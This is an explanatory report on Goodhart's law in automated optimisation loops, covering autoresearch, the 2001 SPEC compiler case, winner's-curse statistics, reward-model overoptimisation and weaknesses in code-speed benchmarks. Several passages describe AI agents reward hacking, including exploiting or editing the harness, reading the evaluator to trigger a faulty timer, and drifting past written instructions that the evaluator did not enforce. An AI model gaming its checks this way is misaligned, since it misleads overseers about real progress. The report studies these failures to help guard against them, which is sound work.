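# Goodhart's law in automated optimisation: fake gains from weak benchmarks and incomplete product metrics

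## Keep-if-better loops and Goodhart's law

A keep-if-better loop proposes a change, measures it, keeps it if a score improves, discards it otherwise, and repeats. Engineers have tuned software this way for decades. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small version in which the changes come from an AI coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. "Autoresearch" became the popular name for the practice. The main weakness of such loops, which predates AI, is that the score only stands in for what people want. A loop that optimises the score hard can raise it while the thing people want stays the same or gets worse. Goodhart's law is the general form of this observation.

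### How the loop works

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, set an agent to improve the training of a small language model overnight on one graphics processor. Three files matter. `prepare.py` contains the fixed constants, the data preparation and the evaluation code, and the agent may not edit it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and there the agent may change anything: the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size. `program.md` contains instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises. The loop then runs as follows:

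1. The agent edits `train.py` to try out an idea.
2. The script trains the model for five minutes.
3. The evaluation code computes the score.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent logs the result and starts again.

At this pace the loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 while the user sleeps. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. The score does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the loop can compare very different designs.

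Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, formalised the same procedure in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026). At each step k, up to a budget K, the agent proposes a script τₖ and a fixed evaluator S scores it. The new script replaces the best one so far, τ_best, only if S(τₖ) is better than S(τ_best), whatever the reason for the improvement.

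That omission matters because the score the loop optimises is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the people running the loop want, and the two can differ. Karpathy's user wants to wake up to "(hopefully) a better model", while the proxy is the score after five minutes of training on one machine. A progress chart from the repository, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, with a caption asserting that every kept change helped. One of them halved the batch size so that the model could take more training steps in the time allowed. That is a sensible way to improve the five-minute score, but it may or may not suit a training run of several days.

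A fake gain is an improvement in the proxy without a matching improvement in the goal. Shin's experiment contains a likely example. He had agents search for better ways of combining 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth, scoring each attempt on data up to 2016. Three separate searches, totalling 661 experiments, each found a method that beat the simple average of the forecasts. Shin then scored the three winners on data from 2017 to 2025, which he assembled only after the searches had ended. Two kept part of their lead. The third had cut the error by 19% on the search data, but on the later data its error was 9% larger than the simple average's. Shin cautions that 36 quarters are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

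The harness is the program that runs each candidate, checks its output and records the score. (Some engineers also use this word for the software wrapped around an AI model, which this report calls a scaffold.) A keep-if-better loop needs a harness that the optimiser cannot alter, but Karpathy's design relies mostly on written instructions to prevent changes. The evaluation function is in the protected file, but the editable file calls that function, prints the result and enforces the five-minute limit. No code stops the agent from deleting the limit. A fork (a modified copy) of *autoresearch* for Apple computers also relies on a written instruction, listed under things the agent cannot do. Shin points out that written instructions do not bind an agent the way executable code does, and his logs support this. He had told the agents not to combine the forecasting method under study with others.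 As easy improvements ran out, the searches drifted towards doing so anyway, because the evaluator rewarded it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, made the original remark in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." For example, a central bank might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with spending, and try to limit it. Banks and their customers would then move business into assets that the measure leaves out, and it would stop tracking spending. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge web page about the law, repeats the standard explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset.

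The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of the auditing of British universities. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written in 1996 that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the examination grade. The more universities expect students to reach a given class of degree, the less that class distinguishes one student from another. The social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart did.

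Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selection relies on an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, M = G + ε, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ε random error. Choosing the highest M therefore favours both a high G and a high ε. If an agent times a hundred equally fast versions of a function and keeps the quickest, it keeps the one whose run the operating system happened to interrupt least.

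*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary sorting routines, speed on small test files is a fair guide to speed on large ones. But the routine that is fastest on the small files may be fast because it keeps the whole file in the processor's cache, which is too small for large files.

In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Fast programs tend to execute few instructions, but an agent that replaces many fast instructions with a few slow ones lowers the count without changing the running time.

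*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a computer maker that knows buyers compare machines by a published test can tune its products to that test.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests, as a rough rule, that regressional effects appear under weak optimisation, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones as the optimiser gets stronger. If this holds, a proxy that behaved well over ten hand-made changes has passed only the easiest test, and a loop that tries thousands may break it with little warning. The paper adds that the adversary need not be a person, since a search through a large enough space of programs will find some that work against the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) ties the severity of the harm to how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount.

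### A compiler and a benchmark in 2001

Computer makers faced these problems long before coding agents existed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or workloads with a rule for turning results into a score. Around 2000, the leading benchmark for workstations was SPEC CPU2000, from an industry consortium called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. Its floating-point half, SPECfp2000, consisted of fourteen mostly scientific programs. Each program's ratio is a reference time divided by the measured time, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fourteen ratios (the fourteenth root of their product). Vendors could not change the programs' source code, but they could choose the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions.

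One of the fourteen programs, 179.art, simulates a neural network that recognises images. In SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for a Sun workstation tested that April, 179.art took 226 seconds with compiler settings tuned for each program and 267 seconds with shared settings. In November Sun tested a machine with the same 900 MHz clock speed and a pre-release version of its next compiler, and 179.art took 31.8 seconds, according to the second *CFP2000 Result* (2001).

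| | April 2001 test | November 2001 test |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Forte 6 | Forte 7, early access |
| 179.art, tuned settings | 226 s | 31.8 s |
| 179.art, common settings | 267 s | 31.8 s |
| 177.mesa, tuned settings | 299 s | 290 s |
| SPECfp2000 score | 410 | 731 |

The software engineer Dan Luu, in *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), puts the speed-up at twelvefold, but the published times support a factor of 7.1 with tuned settings and 8.4 with common ones. Besides changing the compiler, Sun had revised the chip and doubled the memory. But 177.mesa ran on the same two machines and barely got faster, so a generally faster computer cannot explain a sevenfold jump. The headline score is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of any one program, but 179.art still raised it by 15%. With 179.art held at its April speed, the November score would be about 635.

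John McCalpin, a performance specialist at IBM, followed the affair on a public discussion group. In *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, McCalpin (2003) reported that he had found a second case, in which a new compiler option made another program, 171.swim, 4.6 times faster. He too gave a factor of 7.1 for the "now infamous" 179.art hack. Together the two changes raised a related SPEC score by about 28%. McCalpin accepted that the 171.swim optimisation was valid, because the program still computed the right answers and finished sooner. He objected that the technique would be "very brittle", because it depended on details of how that one program was written, and customers had almost no way of telling whether the compiler would speed up their own code in the same way.

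McCalpin worked for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but he had described similar work at IBM. McCalpin (2001) explained in *Re: Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* that SPEC had altered 171.swim so that a diagnostic loop ran at every step instead of about once in 800. SPEC had also added an obscure line that kept many compilers from reordering the loop. Most affected machines lost at least half their speed. In a customer's program, he would have fixed the code. Because the benchmark's source was frozen, IBM's compiler team had to teach the compiler to recognise loops of that form, which took far more effort. He asked how many variations of the line a compiler must handle before the optimisation counts as general-purpose. There is no sharp answer, and the same difficulty arises in deciding whether an agent's improvement is real.

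The proxy was also weak before anyone gamed it. McCalpin had reviewed the fourteen programs with colleagues and judged that six were definitely unrepresentative of what people bought computers to run and that two might represent economically important uses. Buyers got some warning at the time. When Sun advertised a new chip as up to 72% faster on benchmarks, although its clock was only 100 MHz faster, the trade magazine eWEEK quoted an analyst who understood that much of the gain came from the new compiler.

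### What agents changed

Sun's and IBM's results both took skilled compiler engineers. Anyone could invent a small, flattering test, but few organisations had both the rare expertise and the time needed to beat a large, respected suite by illegitimate means. Luu argues that coding agents have removed this barrier. He had an agent build a text-search engine that got a winning score on a broad public benchmark without being the faster engine in general use. By his account, faking such a result by hand would once have taken a good understanding of search algorithms, low-level processor instructions and compilers. Now it takes "a few minutes of typing", and it can happen whether or not the person typing wants it to.

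Luu, an engineer, reports seeing a fake performance claim at least once a week, though this is his impression and he gives no count. He also says that real performance gains are easier to make than ever, and suspects that many companies are quietly making them. Both follow from experiments becoming easier to run. A loop that runs a hundred experiments a night will find more real improvements than an engineer who tries three, but it will also find more unintended ways to raise the score.

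### Four sources of fake gain

Noise is the simplest source of fake gains. Measurements vary from run to run, so a rule that keeps whatever scored best will keep some changes that were just lucky, even if no one cheats and the changes contain nothing odd.

Overfitting means fitting a solution to particular test cases in a way that makes it do worse on new cases of the same kind. The usual check is to test whether a gain carries over to held-out cases, which the optimiser neither sees nor selects on. Shin's data from 2017 onwards were held out in this sense. Karpathy's loop decides what to keep by the score on its validation text, so that text is not held out, even though the model never trains on it.

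An agent exploits the harness when it raises its recorded score by interfering with the measurement. For example, an agent that removed the time limit from `train.py` would score better by training for longer, and the log would show an ordinary improvement. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean raising the score in any way its designers did not intend, including overfitting and harness exploits.

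The remaining source of fake gains is qualities that the score omits. Even when the measurement is accurate and the gain carries over to new cases, a change can be bad because it worsens something nobody measured, such as memory use, code readability or a feature that some users relied on. The instructions in the Apple fork of *autoresearch* list memory as a "soft constraint" and tell the agent to weigh a small improvement against the ugliness of the code that produces it, which leaves the decision to the agent's judgement. A stricter design uses a guardrail metric, a second measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much it improves the main score. A loop with a guardrail on memory would reject a faster program that needed twice as much of it, but would still accept one that was harder to read unless readability was measured too.

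## How picking the best score inflates it

We can work out how large the fake gains from noise can get using only the model behind regressional Goodhart, in which the score is the goal plus random error. For a patch (a proposed code change), this gives M = G + ξ, where M is the measured speed-up, G is the true speed-up and ξ is the measurement error.

### How much of a measured gain is real

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are σG and σξ. Independence gives Cov(G, M) = σG² and Var(M) = σG² + σξ². Let b be the ratio of the two, σG² / (σG² + σξ²). The remainder G − bM then has zero covariance with M, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Knowing M therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, which averages zero, so

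E[G | M = m] = m · σG² / (σG² + σξ²)

The fraction b, called the shrinkage factor, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between patches. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1% and errors one of 2%, b is 1/5, and a measured 5% gain reflects a true gain of 1% on average. The true gains of such patches have a standard deviation of about 0.9%, so roughly one in eight of the patches that measure 5% faster actually makes the program slower.

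Scores of 5% turn up often because a loop tries many patches. If 100 patches do nothing, their scores are pure error. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.5, so with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best patch looks about 5% faster. The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries, n, roughly as √(2 ln n), and the best of 1,000 such patches looks 6.5% faster.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that researchers define its size in different ways. If the true effects of the 100 patches have a standard deviation of 1%, the winner scores 5.6% on average but has a true effect of 1.1%, while the best patch in the batch has a true effect of 2.5%. The winning score is therefore 4.5 points above the chosen patch's true effect and 3.1 points above the best patch's. Choosing a patch requires neither figure, because the top scorer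 is still the best choice as long as the errors are equally large for every patch, even though its score overstates its effect.

The formula assumed that the average patch has no effect. If its true effect is μ instead, the estimate becomes μ + b(m − μ), and μ may well be negative. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. If the average patch slows a program by 1% and the other figures stay as above, a measured 5% gain corresponds to an expected true gain of 0.2%, and patches with a measured gain below 4% slow the program on average.

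Correcting for this inflation can remove more than half of a reported improvement. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight rounds of changes to the instructions of a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. In each round they tested up to three candidates on real users for about 48 hours and kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day. Seven rounds produced a winner, and the seven measured gains compound to 29.4%. Shrinking each gain towards the average of all the candidates tested reduces the total to 13.2%. Only two of the seven winners were statistically convincing on their own. Next-day return across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways too, and Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation.

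### Adding up gains from patches that do nothing

A loop repeats the comparison many times, and the total it reports depends on what it compares each candidate with.

One convention is to time the version to beat again alongside every candidate. If each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between two timings has a standard deviation of 2% × √2, or 2.8%. A patch that has no effect will appear faster half the time, and when it does, its apparent gain will average 2.8% × √(2/π), or about 2.3%. After 40 trials of such patches, the loop will have accepted about 20. Multiplying their apparent gains gives 1.0226²⁰ ≈ 1.56, a recorded speed-up of about 56% for a program that is no faster than it was at the start. At 12 experiments an hour, this takes less than three and a half hours. Timing the last version directly against the first would reveal the error.

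Karpathy's and Shin's loops follow the other convention, storing the best score so far and accepting a patch only if it beats that score. Under this rule, a loop accepts about three of the same 40 patches and reports a total of about 4%.

However, storing the incumbent's score can block real improvements. If luck has made that score 4.3 points too high, a patch that is 1% faster needs an error of more than 3.3 points in its favour to beat it, which happens about one time in twenty. If both were timed again, the patch would win 64% of the time, but a patch that is 1% slower would also win 36% of the time.

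Hu and Tang call this blocking effect lock-in and found signs of it. Their loops reused one small set of test items to score candidates throughout the run. With 16 items, the measured gain from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by a model that assumes fresh items each time. This gap is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. For changes accepted in the first round, where no earlier selection could interfere, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, though the predictions were several points off in individual settings.

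By the end of a run, the loops' own scores exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Noise causes much of this gap, and repeated queries to the same test set add some overfitting. The clearest fake gain came on a task of classifying bank customers' questions, where loops with 16 items raised their own score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

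In Hu and Tang's tests, scoring the first and current versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried requiring a larger measured gain before accepting a change, with the threshold set by the shrinkage formula. This improved single decisions, but over whole runs it did not beat keeping every change that scored higher. These experiments tested instructions for small models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to program speed.

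### When harder selection does harm

With independent normal errors, the expected goal value rises in a straight line with the score. Selecting harder for high scores then never lowers the expected goal value, but the gain is smaller than the scores indicate. This can change if the errors have heavy tails or depend on the goal.

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but still likely enough to matter. In a power law, for instance, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x, far more slowly than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, varied the shapes of the two distributions, and examined what happens among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks.

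When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades to zero as selection gets harder, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. Cases like this, where further selection is merely useless, are called weak Goodhart. With the same bounded goal and a power-law error, the expected goal rises at first, then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate. During the fall, the correlation among top scorers is negative, which is the definition of strong Goodhart. If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal does, the score remains an excellent guide however hard the selection.

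A toy example shows why the true gain can eventually fall as more patches are tried. The patches are as before, with true effects of 1% and errors of 2%, except that one in 1,000 now trips a fault that makes the timer record zero regardless of the code's speed. The best of 10 patches is truly 0.7% faster on average, and the best of 100 is 1.0% faster. The best of 1,000 is only 0.5% faster, because 63% of such batches contain a faulty patch, which always wins. With 10,000 patches a fault is almost certain, and the winner is no better on average than a patch picked at random.

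El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the heavy-tailed cases: if score and goal have correlation ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) risks being counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% would be risky under this rule. Keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since in their example with two power laws the problem begins only when selection is much stricter.

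*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection gets stronger, the expected goal value returns to its average without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit. In the first case the search is wasted, because the winner is on average no better than a random candidate. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal.

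In software, such dependence could arise when a patch runs fast in the benchmark because it skips a necessary check. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts the possible outcomes of increasingly strong selection into four classes.

| Outcome | Correlation of score and goal among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
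| No Goodhart | stays positive | reaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | reaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

"Strong" is therefore a more severe verdict here than in the earlier paper, where a negative correlation among top scorers was enough.

Dropping independence did not give Majka and El-Mhamdi a general theorem. They worked out two families of distributions. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the slope of the expected goal against the score becomes

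(σG² + c) / (σG² + σξ² + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, σG² > σξ². This guarantees a positive slope whatever the covariance, so the outcome is benign. Without this assumption, normally distributed errors can do harm if they are large and tend to raise the scores of worse patches. In the running example, the error varies more than the goal (4 against 1), and with a covariance of −1.5 the slope is −1/4. A patch that measures 5% faster is then 1.25% slower on average.

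In the second family, the goal is exponentially distributed, so it cannot fall below zero, and the error follows a power law, constructed so that the largest errors occur with the smallest values of the goal. Harder selection drives the goal towards zero, which is the strong case. Within this family, a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest. This single constructed example shows that the outcome is possible, but not how common it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the harm has no limit, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal.

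Dependence can also stall a search without reversing it. Kwa and colleagues describe a measurement that is exact for candidates far from the average and noisy for those within one standard deviation of it. The error is unbiased and light-tailed, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with lucky errors. (They give the limit of the expected goal as zero. Their numbers actually lead to one standard deviation above average, but the search stalls either way.)

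### Reward-model curves

Language-model researchers have measured the rise and fall directly. Developers often train a chatbot by asking people which of two responses they prefer, fitting a reward model that predicts those preferences, and optimising the chatbot against the reward model's score, which is the proxy. A simple way to optimise against it is best-of-n, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, just as a loop might pick the highest-scoring of 100 patches.

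An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that picking the best score can lower quality even without random noise. A model gives one of three responses, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and quality are positively correlated on ordinary samples because the third response is rare. But best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, so it selects the third response more often as n grows. Average quality is 0.74 with one sample, peaks at 0.84 with four or five, drops to 0.47 with 100 and approaches 0.4 as n increases further.

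Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced such curves for real reward models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of expensive human judgements, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score, R, as they went.

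They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of how much more probable the optimised model makes its responses than the initial model did. With d = √KL, and with α and β as constants fitted to each proxy, the curves were

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

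For best-of-n the divergence has a closed form, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. If all possible responses are ranked by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. For large n the divergence grows like log n, so d, the square root of the divergence, grows like √(log n). The best of n normal draws grows in the same way, which is why the square root is the natural scale. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold score would rise linearly with d. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the downward bend, the β term, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

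Later work has confirmed that true reward rises and then falls as optimisation increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), true reward under a learned checker peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Under a checker that ran the candidates, true reward kept rising, to 0.83. The paper's conclusion that reality cannot be gamed is too strong for software, because a checker that runs code is still a program with a finite set of tests.

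Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence and can exceed the true value. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same response rarely appears twice, as with long texts.

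Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Light-tailed, independent errors cannot produce the decline, so they suggest that the errors depend on quality, meaning that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the response worse. They could not rule out heavier tails in the models that Gao's team used. The method of optimisation also matters. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this limit prevents the severe failures that are possible when only a KL penalty restrains training.

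Gao's team found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With C comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log C, K), so optimising beyond K ≈ log C gains nothing and risks a decline. They tested the log C part of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data. If it is strictly proportional to √(log C), 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise it by only 40%.

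### Agents that can read the evaluator

These curves describe optimisers that have no access to how the score is computed. Best-of-n draws responses without using the score and then picks the highest scorer, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model in small steps towards responses that scored well. A search of ten samples will usually miss an unintended route to a high score that turns up once in 1,000. Optimisation pressure builds gradually, and someone could stop at the gold score's peak.

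A coding agent may be able to exploit a faulty benchmark without trying many candidates. Karpathy's rules forbid the agent to edit the evaluation code, but not to read it. In the toy example with the faulty timer, an agent that read the timer's code could find the fault and trigger it on its first attempt. Neither of the usual measures of optimisation would reveal this. The number of candidates would be one, and the KL divergence from the initial model would be zero, because a keep-if-better loop changes the program, not the agent's weights. Gao and colleagues warned that even within their setting KL is a poor way to compare different methods, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They also judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the laws may not hold once models can.

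Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, highly competent pursuit of a flawed objective ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe.

Reading the evaluator can also help. An agent that understands the program may propose changes for sound reasons, which raises the average true effect μ and makes a measured gain more believable than the same gain from a random edit. The reward-model curves cannot show which effect is larger for a particular agent and harness. Finding out requires measuring the goal itself, or something closer to it than the score the agent can see.

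## Timing noise and the choice of summary score

A software speed benchmark times programs and combines the timings into one score. Noise in the timings can make a useless patch look like an improvement, and the rule for combining them determines how much each real improvement affects the score.

### Why the same program takes different times

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, even on the same input. The operating system may pause it to run something else, and other programs compete with it for memory bandwidth. Data that was in the processor's cache during one run may have to come from slower main memory in the next. The first run is often the slowest because the program is still loading libraries and filling caches. Engineers therefore usually do a few untimed warm-up runs before measuring.

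The measured speed-up can also depend on the machine. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) timed the same patches on three machines and got quite different speed-ups, which they attributed to differences in processors, cache sizes and memory bandwidth.

Timing noise affects short tests most, since a delay of 5 milliseconds adds 10% to a test that lasts 50 milliseconds but only 0.1% to one that lasts 5 seconds. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to write faster code, changes the tests before comparing ways of rewarding speed. Some older benchmarks have no safeguards against timing noise. According to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026), EffiBench and Mercury run each program only once per task.

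Repeating a measurement doesn't remove errors caused by the timer's design. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), agents optimised programs for a new AI chip. The original grader timed two clusters of the chip with a single window, so an offset between the clusters counted as running time. The offset added a median of 12,500 cycles to one program, and changes to the program did not affect it. A later grader timed each cluster separately, which cut the error to between 1,000 and 2,000 cycles.

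### How three benchmarks compute a score

Three recent benchmarks test how well coding agents can speed up open-source software, mostly Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. Each task comes with a reference patch, which is the change a human expert made to speed up the code.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) times the libraries' own unit tests, which developers wrote to check correctness. After a warm-up, the harness runs each test 20 times on the old code and 20 times on the new, and discards outliers. It then shortens the old times by 1%, 2% and so on, and records as the gain the largest reduction at which the new code is still faster by a statistically significant margin. The benchmark's score is the arithmetic mean of these gains, first over the tests in a task and then over tasks. The expert patches score 10.85%, and the best agent in the original study scored 2.26%.

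GSO uses purpose-written tests, some of them hidden from the agent. It compares the speed of the agent's code with that of the expert's on each test and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios, which is the number of ratios divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A correct patch that reaches 95% of the expert's speed by this measure counts as a success, and the score is the percentage of tasks that succeed.

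In *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), each task has one workload, and the agent's result is its speed-up divided by the expert's. If a patch breaks the library's tests, the harness scores it as though the agent had changed nothing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with any ratio below 0.001 set to 0.001.

### Replaying the expert patches

All three designs assume that the expert's patch is faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this by replaying all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but some used Intel chips and others AMD, on platforms released between 2019 and 2025.

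For each task, they also reapplied the rule that had qualified it for the benchmark. GSO requires every test to run at least 1.2 times faster (1.1 for tasks with few tests). SWE-Perf requires a gain above 5% on its conservative measure. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched code's timings.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
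| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Expert patch faster than original code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in run time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays, in points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Passing all twelve replays is a strict requirement. If the replays were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. A task fails if a single test falls below its threshold in one replay, so GSO loses 52 tasks at the last step even though their expert patches were faster than the original code every time. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted the usable tasks.

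SWE-Perf has a more serious problem. Most of its expert patches produced almost no measurable gain, even though its timings varied the least of the three. (The median of −0.03% comes from the benchmark's conservative measure, so the raw difference in run time may be larger.) Its tests take only 0.28 seconds on average and may hardly exercise the code that the patch speeds up. Selection probably made this worse, because He and colleagues kept 140 of 1,696 candidates based on noisy measured gains, some of which were probably luck. If an expert patch brings no gain on the scoring machine, an agent can match the expert by leaving the code unchanged.

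### What each average makes worth optimising

If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks, a ratio of 1.0, but has a ratio of only 0.05 on the tenth, the arithmetic mean of its ratios is 0.905, the geometric mean 0.741 and the harmonic mean 0.345. The choice of mean also affects what the agent should do next.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Share of tasks at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
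| Starting point | 0.905 | 0.741 | 0.345 | 90% |
| Double the weak task's ratio | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.526 | 90% |
| Double one good task's ratio | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.351 | 90% |
| Double all nine good tasks' ratios | 1.805 | 1.383 | 0.408 | 90% |

The most effective way to raise the arithmetic mean is to make fast results faster. Doubling any task's result raises the geometric mean, which SPEC used, by the same factor. Doubling the one weak result raises the harmonic mean more than doubling all nine others. None of these changes affects a pass rate, and a loop optimising it should work only on tasks just below the threshold.

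GSO rejects the geometric mean because agents could game it. A patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower has a geometric mean speedup of 10, but a harmonic mean of 0.2. SWE-Perf's arithmetic mean is less affected by huge values than the one in the table, because it averages percentage reductions in time, which cannot exceed 100%. However, it gives a slowed test a gain of zero, the same as an unchanged one, so an agent is not penalised for slowing some tests to speed up others.

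A few tasks dominate the SWE-fficiency score. Each task adds the reciprocal of its ratio to the denominator of the harmonic mean, so the weak task in the example above accounts for 20 of the 29 units. Chen and colleagues computed these weights for eight public submissions and found that the worst ten of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total. The submission using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 overall, and a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for 33.6% of its total weight. Matching the expert on that task would have raised the score to about 0.34.

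A ratio this low doesn't necessarily mean that the agent slowed the program down. If the expert made a program 750 times faster and the agent's patch failed the tests, the patch counts as no speedup and the agent's ratio is 1/750, or 0.00133. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, object that a failed patch lowers the score far more on some tasks than on others, depending on how well the expert did, and report GSO's pass rate instead. Heavy penalties make sense when one slow operation can spoil a product, but here the heaviest penalty may fall on code that is exactly as fast as before.

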